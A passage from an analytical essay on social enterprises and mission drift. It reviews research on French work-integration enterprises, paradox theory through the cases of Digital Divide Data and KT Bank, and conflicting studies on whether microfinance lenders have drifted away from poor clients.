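If imprinting helps workers but reduces productivity, a WISE would want to keep the benefit and limit the loss. Battilana and colleagues compared case studies of WISEs to find out how. One effective approach was to assign social and economic work to different groups and create "spaces of negotiation", where members of the two groups discuss the trade-offs they face.

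According to Battilana's essay, social workers were responsible for the workers' support and well-being, and production supervisors for their productivity and the quality of their work. The two groups met to discuss conflicts between social and financial goals until they agreed on what to do. A typical dispute was about how many hours workers should spend on the production line and how many with social workers.

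A worker may have an appointment about his housing on the morning a large order is due. The supervisor wants him at his bench, and the social worker knows he could lose his flat. They might reschedule the appointment, borrow someone from another team, or tell the customer the order will be late. If such clashes keep happening, they can agree to hold most counselling sessions on the quietest afternoon of the week. The workers would get the same help, and the WISE would lose less production. In the first row of the table above, halving the productivity lost from 2 to 1 would raise the net effect from 2 to 2.5 without making anyone care less about the mission.

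The Bolivian lender Caja Los Andes instead gave both goals to the same employees. Battilana argues that a WISE couldn't integrate its work as fully, because its customers are not the people it helps and some of its social and commercial activities are inherently distinct.

Putting one person in charge of both production and counselling is also risky in practice, because in a busy month she might postpone the counselling and nobody else would have a duty to notice. A social worker with a separate job is more likely to object, but separating the jobs also creates more conflict. Battilana reports that some social workers and commercial staff in French WISEs opposed each other so strongly that the conflict threatened to paralyse their organizations. Separate groups with no regular way to settle disputes could end up like the rival camps at BancoSol.

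### When negotiation is likely to work

Battilana and colleagues regard spaces of negotiation as effective only under certain conditions. Battilana's description of the two groups talking until they agree suggests one condition, that neither group can overrule the other. If a WISE's director always sided with production, the supervisors would have no reason to give way, and the WISE could neglect its workers even if it held a meeting every week.

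Reaching agreement can also take a long time, and a customer may not wait. Someone then has to break the deadlock, and that person's priorities start to matter a great deal. Battilana leaves open whether a hierarchy helps or hinders such organizations, and suggests it may depend on how closely they integrate social and economic work.

The staff could also drift from the mission through negotiated compromises. They might agree to cut counselling from three hours a week to two and a half during a difficult winter, and to two hours the next year. The social workers would consent to each cut, and there would be no visible conflict. The founders' early social emphasis could help by giving the staff a standard to judge each cut against, but a written minimum would be easier to enforce after the founders had left.

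The evidence that these meetings help is weaker than the evidence that imprinting and productivity are related. The 2015 article attributes the finding to comparing case studies, while Battilana's essay presents it as a result of the panel data analysis. The difference matters because case studies can show in detail how meetings settled disputes at particular WISEs, but they can't establish how much the average WISE would gain from holding them.

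Good results may also have made the meetings possible. A WISE with healthy sales can afford to employ separate social workers and pay everyone for an hour in a meeting, and colleagues who already respect each other will find it easier to agree. The average WISE had about nine full-time staff besides the workers it was training, so some were probably too small to have two distinct groups. A better test would introduce regular meetings at some WISEs and not at others, then compare the changes in productivity and in workers' later employment. Battilana's 2018 list of subjects for future studies still included how separating or integrating activities affects mission drift.

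### Beyond French work integration

The finding may not transfer easily even to WISEs in other countries. According to a European policy brief by WISESHIFT, WISEs in Croatia, Italy and Serbia are more likely to keep the people they train, partly because these enterprises receive little public support. A low rate of placement in outside jobs would be a poor sign for a WISE that aims to move people on, but not for one that offers them permanent work. The link between productivity and social performance may also be stronger where workers stay, because the WISE must keep earning enough to pay them. In France itself, according to WISESHIFT, policymakers are discussing whether to treat WISEs mainly as a step toward other employment.

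*A la recherche d'un équilibre dans la gestion des tensions* (2019) observes that research on tensions in social enterprises has concentrated on work integration organizations, most of them private companies. In other hybrids, such as microfinance lenders, the direct and indirect effects could have quite different sizes. A lender whose founders insisted on serving remote villages would have higher costs, but a loan officer doesn't have to take borrowers away from work that pays his salary.

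Researchers have also looked for founding effects in ordinary companies. Han and Zheng (2016), in *Why Firms Perform Differently in Corporate Social Responsibility*, used a survey of 1,037 manufacturers in 12 Chinese cities to study how a firm's ownership at its founding affects its protection of workers and the environment. Founding ownership is easier to determine than founders' priorities, but it is a less direct measure of what they wanted, since two private owners can have very different reasons for starting a firm.

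Founders don't have to stress only one goal. Battilana cites a 2014 study by Blake Ashforth and Peter Reingen of a natural-foods cooperative that wrote both moral and practical aims into its mission and bylaws from the start. The bylaws committed it to selling good products at low cost in harmony with ecological principles, and committees of members kept revising them by consensus. The bylaws gave members on each side of a dispute something to appeal to. If WISEs founded this way were as productive as their competitors and still helped their workers as much as the socially imprinted ones, the economic cost would come from founders' neglect of the business rather than their concern for the mission.

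## The view that leaders can keep two missions by treating them as a paradox

Even when an organization's bylaws include both a social and a commercial aim, its leaders will still have to choose between them when money is short. Paradox theory, a school of management research, holds that they should never make that choice permanently. *Toward a Theory of Paradox* (Smith and Lewis, 2011) defines a paradox as "contradictory yet interrelated elements that exist simultaneously and persist over time". On this view, if two missions conflict but also depend on each other, leaders would be making a mistake to give up one for the other.

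Paradox theorists argue that leaders with two missions should expect to face the choice between them repeatedly. For example, a data-entry firm that exists to employ disadvantaged people might have one vacancy and two applicants. One types forty words a minute. The other types eight and has little chance of a job anywhere else. Leaders who rank the missions will always favour the same kind of applicant. Leaders who prefer a fixed trade-off might hire one slow typist for every three fast ones. On the paradox view, both approaches overlook that the firm needs fast typists to keep its customers and needs its customers to pay slow typists, so the right choice will change.

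Lewis and Smith (2014), in *Paradox as a Metatheoretical Perspective*, contrast the paradox view with contingency theory, an older approach in which researchers ask when managers should choose A or B. Paradox theorists ask how an organization can have both. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because a sensible trade-off also changes with circumstances. A firm that always gives its two goals the same weight will still hire more fast typists when it is about to lose a customer. Paradox theorists also claim that leaders who expect the conflict to return will handle it better than leaders who think they have settled it.

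### Digital Divide Data's first years

The most detailed evidence on hybrids comes from Digital Divide Data (DDD), a nonprofit data-entry business that began in Cambodia. In *Bowing Before Dual Gods*, Smith and Besharov (2017) followed its first ten years. They conducted 34 interviews, concentrating on managers and board members, and observed board meetings. They also collected more than 3,000 documents but relied mainly on 295.

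Jeremy Hockenstein, an American management consultant, visited Cambodia in 2000 and met poor people who had taken computer courses but couldn't find jobs. He and four friends founded DDD the next year. It hired disadvantaged people to do data entry for clients, gave them scholarships, and helped them "graduate" into better-paid jobs.

From 2001 to 2004 the leaders wanted to reach the people in greatest need. They hoped to open offices in rural villages, an idea they called their "thatched hut dream", but started in Phnom Penh, the capital, because it had reliable electricity and internet access. They kept studying villages but never opened an office in one. One concern, recorded in an internal report, was that a few well-paid jobs could divide a village where nearly everyone was poor. In 2003 they opened offices in Battambang, a smaller Cambodian city, and in Vientiane, the capital of Laos.

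Hiring was harder to settle. Early applicants typed about eight words a minute, and some operators didn't know how to save a file, so managers stayed late to redo their work. The human resources manager gave priority to disabled people, orphans and rural migrants, and said skills and experience didn't matter. DDD also hired 18 women rescued from sex trafficking. A board member later recalled that women in their training programme couldn't read Khmer, their own language, and had to learn a foreign one. The general manager in Phnom Penh told the board that the women's low skills were reducing the office's income.

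### The warning of October 2004

At a board meeting in October 2004, a new member who managed a multi-million-dollar business read the accounts and surprised his colleagues by telling them that DDD would run out of cash in less than three months.

Smith and Besharov call people like him guardrails. The term also covers formal structures, such as separate targets or posts for each mission, and outside partners who care mainly about one side. A guardrail is meant to protect one mission by checking the organization when it leans too far toward the other. DDD had others by then, including its new head of sales, who had complained that work was late and poorly done, and the general manager of each office, who was mainly responsible for the business.

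An objection helps only if people act on it without overreacting. Smith and Besharov think DDD's leaders did this because they had a paradoxical frame, a shared understanding that the two missions conflict with each other but also depend on each other. Leaders who cared only about the social mission might have ignored the warning, and leaders who cared only about business might have used it as a reason to stop hiring disadvantaged people.

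The warning came very late, though. Managers already knew that the work was slow and the clients were unhappy, but the board learned how little cash was left only when a newcomer calculated it. Any charity needs someone who can read its accounts, whether or not its leaders treat their missions as a paradox. The episode is therefore strong evidence for having financial expertise on the board, but weaker evidence for the paradox frame.

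### A viable business, then a wider reach

In March 2005 the board spent four hours discussing what the social mission meant. The chair had found five different answers among its members, including helping the most disadvantaged, developing rural areas, and employing operators until they were ready to move on. The board agreed that its primary goal was a sustainable business that would create opportunities for disadvantaged people. It also decided not to open new offices for several years.

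From 2007 DDD recruited through a nonprofit that toured Cambodia testing the aptitude of pupils in their last year of school. The nonprofit's staff also asked how many sheep and goats each family kept and whether it owned a television. DDD could then hire people who were both poor and able, and it moved away from quotas for particular groups.

The leaders strengthened the social guardrails in the same years. They gave each mission its own goals and financial statements and appointed a full-time director for the social one. In 2005 they asked the general manager in Phnom Penh to resign after he repeatedly put efficiency ahead of developing the staff. The operators also formed a union and complained of exploitation after one of them found a newspaper article comparing their pay of about 40 cents an hour with American wages. DDD changed its personnel policies and began explaining its two missions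 to the staff.

A review in 2008 found that DDD employed nearly 500 people and covered its operating costs but had done little to spread its model. This time board members objected that the social mission had fallen behind. In 2009 and 2010 the leaders looked for ways to reach more people, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave them $1 million to plan an office in Kenya. They also considered advising other organizations, investing in them, and campaigning for the model. Feedback from outside advisers, whom DDD called "critical friends", led managers to drop all three ideas and expand the existing business.

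Growth could pull DDD away from the people it wanted to help. When the board discussed opening an office in Bhutan, the Cambodian manager asked how average incomes there compared with those in Cambodia, and where the board would rather create jobs. An American board member said she realized then that she had been counting countries instead of people.

### Structured flexibility

Smith and Besharov turned this history into a model they call structured flexibility, which combines stable commitments to both missions with changing practices for carrying them out. Leaders bring a conflict into the open, reinterpret what the missions require, and then try out several inexpensive practices. Eventually they go too far in one direction, run into a guardrail, and start again. At DDD, a dispute about unskilled recruits led to a new understanding of whom it should help, then to new ways of recruiting,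 and eventually to complaints that its social reach was too narrow.

The model depends on cheap experiments. DDD sent people on feasibility trips and rented temporary space in Battambang before it opened an office there. Leaders can give up an idea more easily when they have spent little on it. The leaders of a lender that had already built forty rural branches would find it harder to change their minds.

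Smith and Besharov also report that the cycles became shorter and the swings less extreme as the leaders gained experience. That is plausible, but three cycles are too few to establish a trend. The first two periods lasted four years each, and the third ended in 2010, when the researchers stopped collecting detailed data.

### Whether the new hiring was adaptation or drift

In 2003 DDD was hiring women who had escaped trafficking and had very little education, but four years later it was using aptitude tests. A critic could reasonably say that DDD had abandoned the people who needed it most and then rewritten its mission to match. This is hard to rule out under the model, because leaders can keep the name of a mission while changing what it means.

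DDD's early documents partly support the leaders. The first funding proposal already put high-quality service first, which it said required the best talent in Cambodia. After that, the founders wanted to employ people who would otherwise struggle to find well-paid work. The hiring of 2003 departed from this proposal, and the tests brought DDD back to it. But the founders' business plan also named women at risk of sex work and people who had lost legs to landmines, and the tests probably excluded many of them.

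DDD had to change something in the cash crisis, since it would have employed nobody if it had gone bankrupt, but that doesn't show this was the only possible change. It could have kept a few places for the least skilled and asked donors to pay for them. In 2009 it planned to use up to $500,000 of donations for scholarships, health care and other benefits, so it was familiar with the idea of donors covering social costs.

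To tell whether DDD was adapting or drifting, researchers would need to know how poor, educated and employable each year's recruits were when they joined. DDD began tracking its social results systematically only in the second period, so they would have to reconstruct the earlier figures from personnel files. The years after 2008 would be the most revealing, because DDD was covering its operating costs by then and a financial emergency could no longer explain a preference for more capable recruits. If recruits were still becoming less disadvantaged each year, that would look like drift. If DDD used its stronger finances to take more people with few skills, the earlier change would look more like a temporary adjustment.

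The published results can't settle this. DDD had helped more than 400 people into better-paid jobs by 2010 and 900 by 2015. These figures include promotions within DDD, although the original plan was to move people into jobs elsewhere. Over the same five years, revenue rose from $2 million to more than $11 million and the workforce grew from about 500 to more than 1,200. Revenue per worker therefore roughly doubled, perhaps because DDD taught its operators to do more valuable work or because it hired people who already could. Smith and Besharov also report that graduates will earn an average of $175,000 more over their lifetimes. This must be a projection, since the earliest graduates had been working for little more than a decade.

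DDD's guardrails also protected some people better than others. The operators could form a union because they already had jobs there, but women DDD no longer hired depended on a board member or a partner charity to speak for them.

### What one success can show

Smith and Besharov chose DDD partly because it had succeeded, and they say that such success is neither easy nor common. One of them was a colleague and friend of the founder, who gave them all the documents on his computer. The friendship gave them unusual access but may also have made it harder to see the founder's decisions as mistakes. But one of the researchers was interviewing people at DDD before anyone knew whether it would survive, and the board minutes were written at the time. These records are much better evidence than successful people's memories of how they succeeded.

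Hockenstein was still chief executive when the study appeared, so it can't separate the effect of the guardrails from the effect of his leadership. The guardrails may have become more than his personal habit, though the evidence is slight. In 2015 DDD hired a former corporate executive as president, who asked what his guardrails were even though he didn't know about the study. The leaders wrote down the social limits on his plans for growth and created two senior posts to balance his focus on the business.

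Grants may also explain part of DDD's success. The Skoll Foundation gave DDD $1 million in 2008 to expand its social impact. This and the later Rockefeller grant together equalled DDD's 2010 revenue. An organization with that much grant money can more easily keep two missions, whether or not its leaders treat them as a paradox.

Hockenstein described profit as a means to the social mission, which sounds like ranking the mission above the business. A leader who ranked them this way would also have cut costs in 2004 and looked for more people to help in 2009. Others at DDD did speak of two equal missions, but DDD's history fits both ways of thinking, so it isn't evidence that either works better.

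### An Islamic bank that left the question open

DDD's leaders repeatedly discussed the conflict openly and agreed on a new answer. KT Bank, Germany's first Islamic bank, got through its founding by leaving much of the conflict unresolved. Gümüsay and colleagues followed the bank for 24 months, until it opened in July 2015, and conducted 73 interviews. Some managers wanted to rebuild banking around Islamic values. Others wanted to obey Islamic rules, such as the ban on charging interest, and otherwise maximize profit.

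Early attempts to impose a common standard went badly. Management planned to ban beards to look professional, but gave up after furious arguments. It then became deliberately vague. An early draft of the mission statement called KT Bank the first provider of Islamic financial products in Germany, while the final version called it "an ethical bank". The bank's logo was a date tree on a green background, which had religious meaning for Muslims and suggested sustainability to others.

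Employees then separated or joined religion and banking as the situation required. Some gathered in the prayer room and discussed how a saying of Muhammad applied to their work. In meetings they talked about risk and cost, and might switch to Turkish to share a religious doubt with a colleague. Gümüsay and colleagues call this elastic hybridity and contrast it with guardrails that managers impose, because managers cannot tell believers how much their faith should count.

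Few employees left, which mattered because the bank struggled to find people who understood both finance and Islam. But a vague purpose can also hide drift. In one meeting, an employee asked a colleague in Turkish whether the customers' share of the profits was too small. The colleague agreed, and both went back to listening. At DDD, a doubt like that might have reached the board. It is also hard to judge later decisions against a purpose that everyone can interpret differently.

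KT Bank had something close to a guardrail in its Ethics Council, which consulted three outside Islamic scholars. The council was officially only advisory because German law gives final authority to a bank's directors, but senior managers said they would follow its advice. The study ended when the bank opened, so it can't show whether they did so when following it meant giving up a profitable deal.

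### Whether paradox theory could be shown wrong

Smith recalls in the Academy of Management's *Why Business Leaders Need to Attend the Paradox Party* that people used to tell her paradox theory wasn't clear enough for organization studies and belonged in philosophy or theology. The complaint has some merit, because Lewis and Smith describe the theory as a general perspective that isn't tied to particular contexts, variables or methods, which makes it too broad for any single study to refute.

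The paradox view is also easy to apply after the fact. If a hybrid keeps both missions, a researcher can say that its leaders embraced the paradox, and if it drifts, that they failed to. If it leans heavily toward profit for five years, the researcher can say that it may be in the middle of a cycle. Smith and Besharov note that in much of the earlier work scholars supplied the label "paradox", whereas DDD's managers used it themselves at a retreat in 2009. But both researchers were at the retreat, and one of them had known DDD since it was founded, so the managers may have picked up the idea from them.

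Jay (2013) studied the Cambridge Energy Alliance, a public-private partnership that promoted energy efficiency. According to *Managing Social-Business Tensions* (Smith, Gonin and Besharov 2013), Jay found that successes for the alliance's social mission were failures for its financial goals, and vice versa. For example, if the alliance persuaded a family to insulate their house but the family hired another firm to do the work, the house would use less energy but the alliance would earn nothing. Smith and Besharov report that its leaders responded to such tensions with new approaches to saving energy. But leaders who can call almost any result a success by one standard or the other may not notice that they are drifting.

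Other critics object to how researchers use the theory. Some worry that the search for best practices has made paradoxes look easier to manage than they are. *Why paradoxical leaders have to be rational*, a conference paper, notes that scholars often present paradox as an alternative to rational decision making. At DDD the two worked together, since a fairly simple cash calculation forced the leaders to reconsider the mission.

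Structured flexibility is specific enough to test. Researchers could choose a group of young hybrids and record how their leaders think about the two missions and what guardrails they have. They would decide in advance how to measure both missions and how long a swing may last before it counts as drift. Ten years later, they could compare these hybrids with similar ones whose leaders openly put one goal first. If the second group kept both missions just as often, the advice to treat them as a paradox would have failed the test.

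They could also test whether the two missions need to be in one organization. One funder pressed DDD for about two years to split its business and its social work into separate organizations. The board refused, partly because it valued what one member called the "healthy tension" between them. If hybrids that separate the two do as well on both missions as those that combine them, that tension may be less useful than the board believed.

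## Whether microfinance institutions have drifted

A history like DDD's can show how one organization kept or lost its mission, but not how often that happens. Researchers can come closest to measuring that in microfinance, where thousands of lenders report their loans, clients and profits in a similar form. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about drift, partly because they compared different things.

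### Profit and outreach under different lending methods

Both sides of the dispute cite *Financial Performance and Outreach* by Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007). It compares 124 microfinance institutions in 49 countries, using one year of accounts for each, mostly from 2002. These institutions weren't typical, because they had good records and were committed to covering their own costs, but they probably served more than half of the world's microfinance clients at the time.

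Cull and colleagues sorted the lenders into three types by lending method. Individual lenders deal with each borrower separately, solidarity lenders use small groups like those of early microfinance, and village banks turn each branch into one large group that partly runs itself.

| | Individual | Solidarity | Village bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lenders | 56 | 48 | 20 |
| Average loan | $1,220 | $431 | $149 |
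| Average loan relative to income per head | 101% | 54% | 20% |
| Borrowers who are women | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Return on assets | 1% | −5% | −8% |
| Subsidized share of funding | 11% | 28% | over 33% |

The lenders with the poorest clients, judged by loan size, lost the most money and relied most on subsidies. The pattern was different among lenders that used the same lending method. Among those that lent to individuals, lenders that covered more of their costs made smaller loans and lent more to women. Among solidarity lenders and village banks, covering costs had no clear connection with loan size.

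Large individual and solidarity lenders made larger loans than small ones did, and fewer of their clients were women. Older individual lenders also made larger loans relative to the incomes of the poorest fifth of the population. Individual lenders had a financial reason to make larger loans, because the cost per dollar lent fell as loan size rose, up to two to three times income per head. Their average loan was about equal to income per head, so most of them could still have lowered that cost by lending larger amounts.

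One year of data per lender isn't enough to establish drift. A lender that made large loans in 2002 may have served shopkeepers since it opened. It may also reach more poor people than a lender with a higher share of poor clients. If 30 percent of a lender's 500,000 clients are poor, it serves 150,000 poor people, while a lender with 20,000 clients, 80 percent of them poor, serves 16,000.

### Rated lenders over several years

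*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) uses rating agencies' reports to follow 379 MFIs in 74 countries over time. The agencies rated the MFIs between 2001 and 2008 and usually collected four years of figures for each, so the data run from 1998 to 2008.

The average loan, adjusted for differences in prices between countries, was 2.2 percent smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though average income per head in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Group lending also became slightly more common. Mersland and Strøm conclude that the industry as a whole had not drifted.

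One of their figures fits that conclusion poorly. Between 2001 and 2007, the share of lenders with an explicit policy of favouring women fell by 35 percent. They mention the decline but give it little weight. Their evidence on rural lending is hard to interpret. They coded urban lenders as 1, rural lenders as 2 and mixed lenders as 3, then reported that the average code had risen. The average would rise whether urban lenders expanded into villages or rural lenders expanded into towns.

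They then asked what made loans larger. Their main estimate compares each lender with its own average over the years. An extra dollar of profit per client was associated with an average loan about $3.03 larger, and an extra dollar of cost per client with one about $3.87 larger. This seems at first to contradict the flat industry average for loan size, since lenders were under pressure to earn more.

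Both findings can be true if costs fall while profits rise. The average lender made a profit of $26 per client and spent $161. If it raised its profit by $10 per client (almost 40 percent) and cut its costs by $8 (5 percent), the estimates imply that its average loan would stay about the same size. The higher profit would add about $30 to the loan, and the lower costs would subtract about $31.

A change in the sample could also keep the average flat. If two lenders raise their average loans from 500 to 600 and a third joins the sample with loans of 300, the average across lenders stays at 500. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that lenders with smaller loans may have been rated later. In one of their estimates, an individual lender's loans grew larger as the lender aged.

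Mersland and Strøm found that average loan size was more strongly linked to cost per client than to profit per client. The cost link held in every estimate. The profit link was only weakly significant in the main estimate and disappeared when they compared changes from one year to the next, although their text describes it as significant throughout. This weakens the case of critics who blame drift on the pursuit of profit, but defenders cannot treat the cost result as settled either, because loan size, profit and cost are all measured per client. If a lender removes 2,000 inactive names from a list of 10,000, all three rise by 25 percent without any change in its lending. Larger loans may also take more work to appraise, so the loans could be causing the higher costs. Mersland and Strøm used earlier values and national economic figures to reduce this problem of causation, but they describe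 the national figures as generally weak for the purpose.

Their advice is to worry less about commercialization and more about efficiency. Whether that advice is good depends on how a lender becomes more efficient. Bos and Millone, two economists who studied a large sample of MFIs, found that lending to women made MFIs more efficient, but so did lending to people who already had other loans. A lender that cut its costs by lending to people with other loans could keep its average loan small while its clients fell deeper into debt. Bos and Millone also found that MFIs became less efficient when they moved away from their original business model. If high costs do push lenders toward larger loans, a change of model could start the drift even if nobody intended to stop serving poor clients.

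### Larger samples that found no drift

Later studies covered many more lenders. *An analysis of the mission drift in microfinance* (Quayes, 2021) examined 1,591 MFIs over sixteen years and found that depth of outreach generally increased and lending to women did not fall.

Jia and Sun (2023), in *Mission drift or mission fulfillment?*, used 17,953 observations of 2,902 MFIs in 122 countries from 1999 to 2017. They fitted growth curves, which estimate how MFIs change over time, and found that MFIs reached poorer clients as their financial returns improved. Lasting differences between MFIs accounted for 39 percent of the variation in depth of outreach (how poor their clients are), so the overall trend is weak evidence about any particular MFI.

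The finding about women is less certain. *The effect of the growth of microfinance institution* (Djekna, 2025) examined 508 MFIs in 80 countries between 1999 and 2018 and found that the share of women among their clients was falling. Djekna's explanation is that lending to women carried less risk, which helped lenders expand, and that they took on other kinds of client as they grew. The number of women borrowers may still have risen, but the falling share contradicts Quayes's result on women, most likely because the samples differ.

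In *Is there a mission drift in microfinance?* (2016), Darko used the poverty of the districts where 118 Ugandan MFIs worked between 2009 and 2013, rather than loan size, to test for drift. The lenders were more likely to target richer districts in the earlier years, whereas drift would have moved them from poorer districts to richer ones. This is a useful check, although a lender can open a branch in a poor district and lend to its richest residents.

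### Studies that found signs of drift

In *An investigation of mission drift in Indian MFI*, Ranjani and Kumar (2018) studied 211 Indian microfinance institutions from 1985 to 2014. They looked at efficiency and equity as well as loan size, because loan size alone is hard to interpret. Changes in average loan size were associated with higher interest rates and higher profits. Equity funding was associated with a move toward safer borrowers, which they regard as mission drift.

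The study covers India, where the crisis in Andhra Pradesh had shown that the danger was real. But a shift toward safer borrowers does not necessarily mean a shift toward richer ones, since a lender that had learned which of its poor clients repaid reliably would make the same shift. The high interest rates are a separate concern, because poor people may pay too much for their loans even if the lender continues to serve them.

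*Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, from the University of Lancashire, makes the strongest recent claim of drift. In its sample of 2,102 MFIs in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016, for-profit lenders had more borrowers and larger loans than nonprofits but did not perform significantly better financially. The study interprets the larger loans as a clear sign of mission drift and suggests that regulators could cap loan sizes.

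For-profit lenders had a simple average of 81,721 borrowers, and nonprofits had 52,276. The average loan equaled 100 percent of national income per head at for-profit lenders and 64 percent at nonprofits. Both figures were about 56 percent higher at for-profit lenders.

The regression results are much larger and harder to believe. They imply that a for-profit lender has about four times as many borrowers as a comparable nonprofit, and that its average loan is larger by 1.38 times income per head, when the average loan in the whole sample was only 0.75 times. The two results are also hard to reconcile, because the estimates hold total assets constant, and a lender with the same assets and four times as many borrowers would normally have to make much smaller loans. The loan-size result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a second measure of depth, which compares a lender's share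 of its country's borrowers with its share of assets, showed no significant difference.

The loan-size gap in the simple averages is more credible, but it doesn't show that lenders changed. The study classifies lenders by whether they are for-profit, and the for-profit group includes companies that were never charities. Its description of commercial MFIs as gradually shifting from welfare toward profit therefore goes beyond what it measured.

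| Study | Lenders | Period | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cull and colleagues | 124 in 49 countries | 1999–2002 | Different lenders, one year each | Mixed, depending on method and size |
| Mersland and Strøm | 379 in 74 countries | 1998–2008 | The industry average, then changes within lenders | No industry drift; larger loans with higher costs |
| Quayes | 1,591 | Sixteen years | Trends over time | Deeper outreach |
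| Jia and Sun | 2,902 in 122 countries | 1999–2017 | Trends over time | Deeper outreach |
| Djekna | 508 in 80 countries | 1999–2018 | Share of women clients | Falling share |
| Ranjani and Kumar | 211 in India | 1985–2014 | Loan size, efficiency and equity | Move toward safer borrowers |
| The Lancashire study | 2,102 in 114 countries | 2002–2016 | For-profit and nonprofit lenders | More borrowers, larger loans |

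### Levels and changes

Suppose that for ten years every for-profit lender makes loans worth 100 percent of income per head, and every nonprofit makes loans worth 64 percent. No lender would have drifted. The Lancashire researchers would correctly find a large gap between the two groups, and Jia and Sun would correctly find no trend over time.

This removes most of the apparent conflict between the Lancashire study and the larger samples. It also applies to *Microfinance institutions' mission drift in macroeconomic context*, in which Xu, Copestake and Peng (2016) found that lenders covering more of their costs made larger loans relative to income. They call this consistent with mission drift, but it is also consistent with lenders having chosen different markets from the start.

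Studies still disagree about how profit relates to mission drift. Xu and colleagues associate financial strength with larger loans, Cull and colleagues found the reverse among individual lenders, and Jia and Sun found that returns and depth of outreach improved together. The direction of the relationship may depend on the lending method or the country, in which case no single estimate for all MFIs will be reliable.

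### Whose average it is

An average across all MFIs can stay flat while commercial lenders drift. About 43 percent of the Lancashire observations came from for-profit lenders. If for-profit and nonprofit lenders started with the same average loan, a 10 percent rise among for-profits and a 7.5 percent fall among nonprofits would almost cancel out. Studies that follow lenders before and after they change legal form address this problem more directly.

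Studies that give every lender equal weight can also miss drift among the largest ones. In a 2004 analysis by Patrick Honohan, cited by Cull and colleagues, the 30 largest of 2,572 microfinance organizations served more than three-quarters of all reported clients. Those 30 would make up about 1 percent of an equally weighted average. If they all moved to richer clients, the average would hardly change, even though most microfinance borrowers worldwide would be dealing with a lender that had drifted. This is a serious gap in the evidence against drift, because larger lenders already tended to make larger loans in 2002.

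A global average can also hide a national problem. In Cambodia, loans were growing much faster than incomes while Jia and Sun's worldwide trend was in the opposite direction.

These studies judge all lenders by whether they reach poor people, though not all lenders promised to. *Redefining mission drift in microfinance* argues for judging each lender by its own stated aims and applies this to ASA, a large Bangladeshi lender. ASA was serving its target clients, but it had defined them so broadly that most of the population qualified. A lender with vague enough aims could therefore meet this standard while lending to almost anyone.

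### Loan size and local incomes

Suppose a lender's average loan rises from $200 to $260 while income per head rises from $1,000 to $1,400. The 30 percent increase in dollars looks like mission drift, but the average loan has fallen from 20 to 18.6 percent of income per head, which suggests that the lender is reaching poorer clients.

The adjustment is necessary because clients need larger loans as prices and incomes rise, but when inequality is rising, the adjusted figure can fall even as a lender moves away from the poor. If most of the growth went to rich people in the capital, the lender's poor neighbours still earn what they did before, and a $260 loan is larger relative to their incomes. Cull and colleagues therefore also divided loan size by the income of the poorest fifth. The average loan from an individual lender was 4.8 times that income, compared with about 1 times average income.

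Inflation has a similar effect. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review answers recent press criticism of growing microloans with figures from ATLAS, a data platform. Over five years, loan sizes rose by 64 percent and prices by 116 percent, so the average loan lost about a quarter of its real value. But that is inflation of almost 17 percent a year, and a few countries with very high inflation may account for much of it. If so, the average would hide loans that grew in real terms elsewhere.

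Xu and colleagues found larger loans relative to income in countries with more foreign investment and more bank credit. A lender there might be making larger loans because its clients have more business opportunities, not because its own priorities have changed.

### Self-reported and rated data

Many studies use the MIX Market, a database to which lenders submit their own figures. Lenders receive up to five diamonds based on how complete and well checked their data are, and the Lancashire researchers used only lenders with at least three. But reporting is voluntary, so a lender can leave out a bad year or an unflattering figure.

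Reichert (2016), in *A meta-analysis examining the nature of trade-offs in microfinance*, tested whether the source of a study's data affects its results. He collected 274 findings from 61 studies and recorded whether each one confirmed a trade-off between social and financial performance. Studies based on the MIX Market were less likely to confirm one than studies based on ratings or on data the researchers gathered themselves. He also describes earlier work by Bauchet and Morduch, who found trade-offs more often in the better-documented MIX records than in a database with looser reporting. Poor data may therefore hide some of the conflict between social and financial goals.

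Reichert's published version (2018) expanded the set to 623 findings from 61 studies. Findings were more likely to show a trade-off when they used depth of outreach, cost to clients or efficiency as the measure. Each study contributed about ten findings on average, and many findings come from the same lenders in the same years, so together they provide much less evidence than 623 independent tests would.

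Data quality doesn't explain this dispute, though. The Lancashire researchers and Ranjani and Kumar used self-reported data and still found signs of drift, while Mersland and Strøm used ratings and found none in the industry average. Lenders seek ratings mainly to attract outside funding, so rated lenders presumably face more commercial pressure than most. Their average loan size didn't generally rise, which is fairly good evidence against general drift, but it would be stronger if lenders didn't choose when to be rated.

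### Lenders that leave the data

Failed lenders stop reporting, which can bias the results in either direction. Suppose five lenders make loans worth 20 percent of income per head and five make loans worth 60 percent, for an average of 40 percent. Even if the surviving lenders change nothing, the average rises to 45 percent if two of the small-loan lenders run out of money, and falls to 35 percent if two of the large-loan lenders collapse after lending too much.

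Comparing each lender with its own past avoids this error only while the lender keeps reporting. Mersland and Strøm had at most six years of data per lender. Jia and Sun's data cover nineteen years but average about six observations per lender, so most lenders were missing for much of the period. The Lancashire estimates of loan size use 1,365 of the 2,102 lenders, partly because the method needs figures from earlier years. This requirement excludes lenders that reported only once, some of which may have closed or had bad news to hide.

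Drift may also take longer than six years to show. BancoSol's average loan was small in its early years and became large only later, so a short panel could have missed the change.

### What the studies jointly support, and what would settle more

The studies found that between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, the typical lender that reported its figures did not move to larger loans relative to local incomes. This counts against the idea that nearly all MFIs soon drift. It doesn't rule out drift among the largest lenders, which serve most clients, or among those that stopped reporting. For-profit and high-cost lenders tended to make larger loans, but these studies can't show how many had abandoned poorer clients to do so.

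More years of data on average loan sizes would add little. Mersland and Strøm themselves asked for data on the share of clients below a fixed poverty line and on the average loan to new customers. Recording both every year for the same lenders, along with any change of owner and the number of poor applicants refused, could settle more of the dispute. The dataset should also count clients as well as lenders, so that each lender's choices can be weighted by how many clients it serves.

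Some of the data needed to measure drift already exist. 60 Decibels' *The 2025 MFI Index* (2025), now in its fourth year, is based on interviews with 24,450 clients of more than 85 lenders in 39 countries, or nearly 290 clients per lender. If all of a lender's interviewed clients had joined recently and the survey reached a similar group five years later, a fall in the share who were poor from 60 to 50 percent would exceed the margin of error on the change, which would be about 8 points. The organizers would also have to keep interviewing clients after a lender was sold and trace the clients of lenders that closed.

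## Whether financial results crowd out social ones because they are easier to measure

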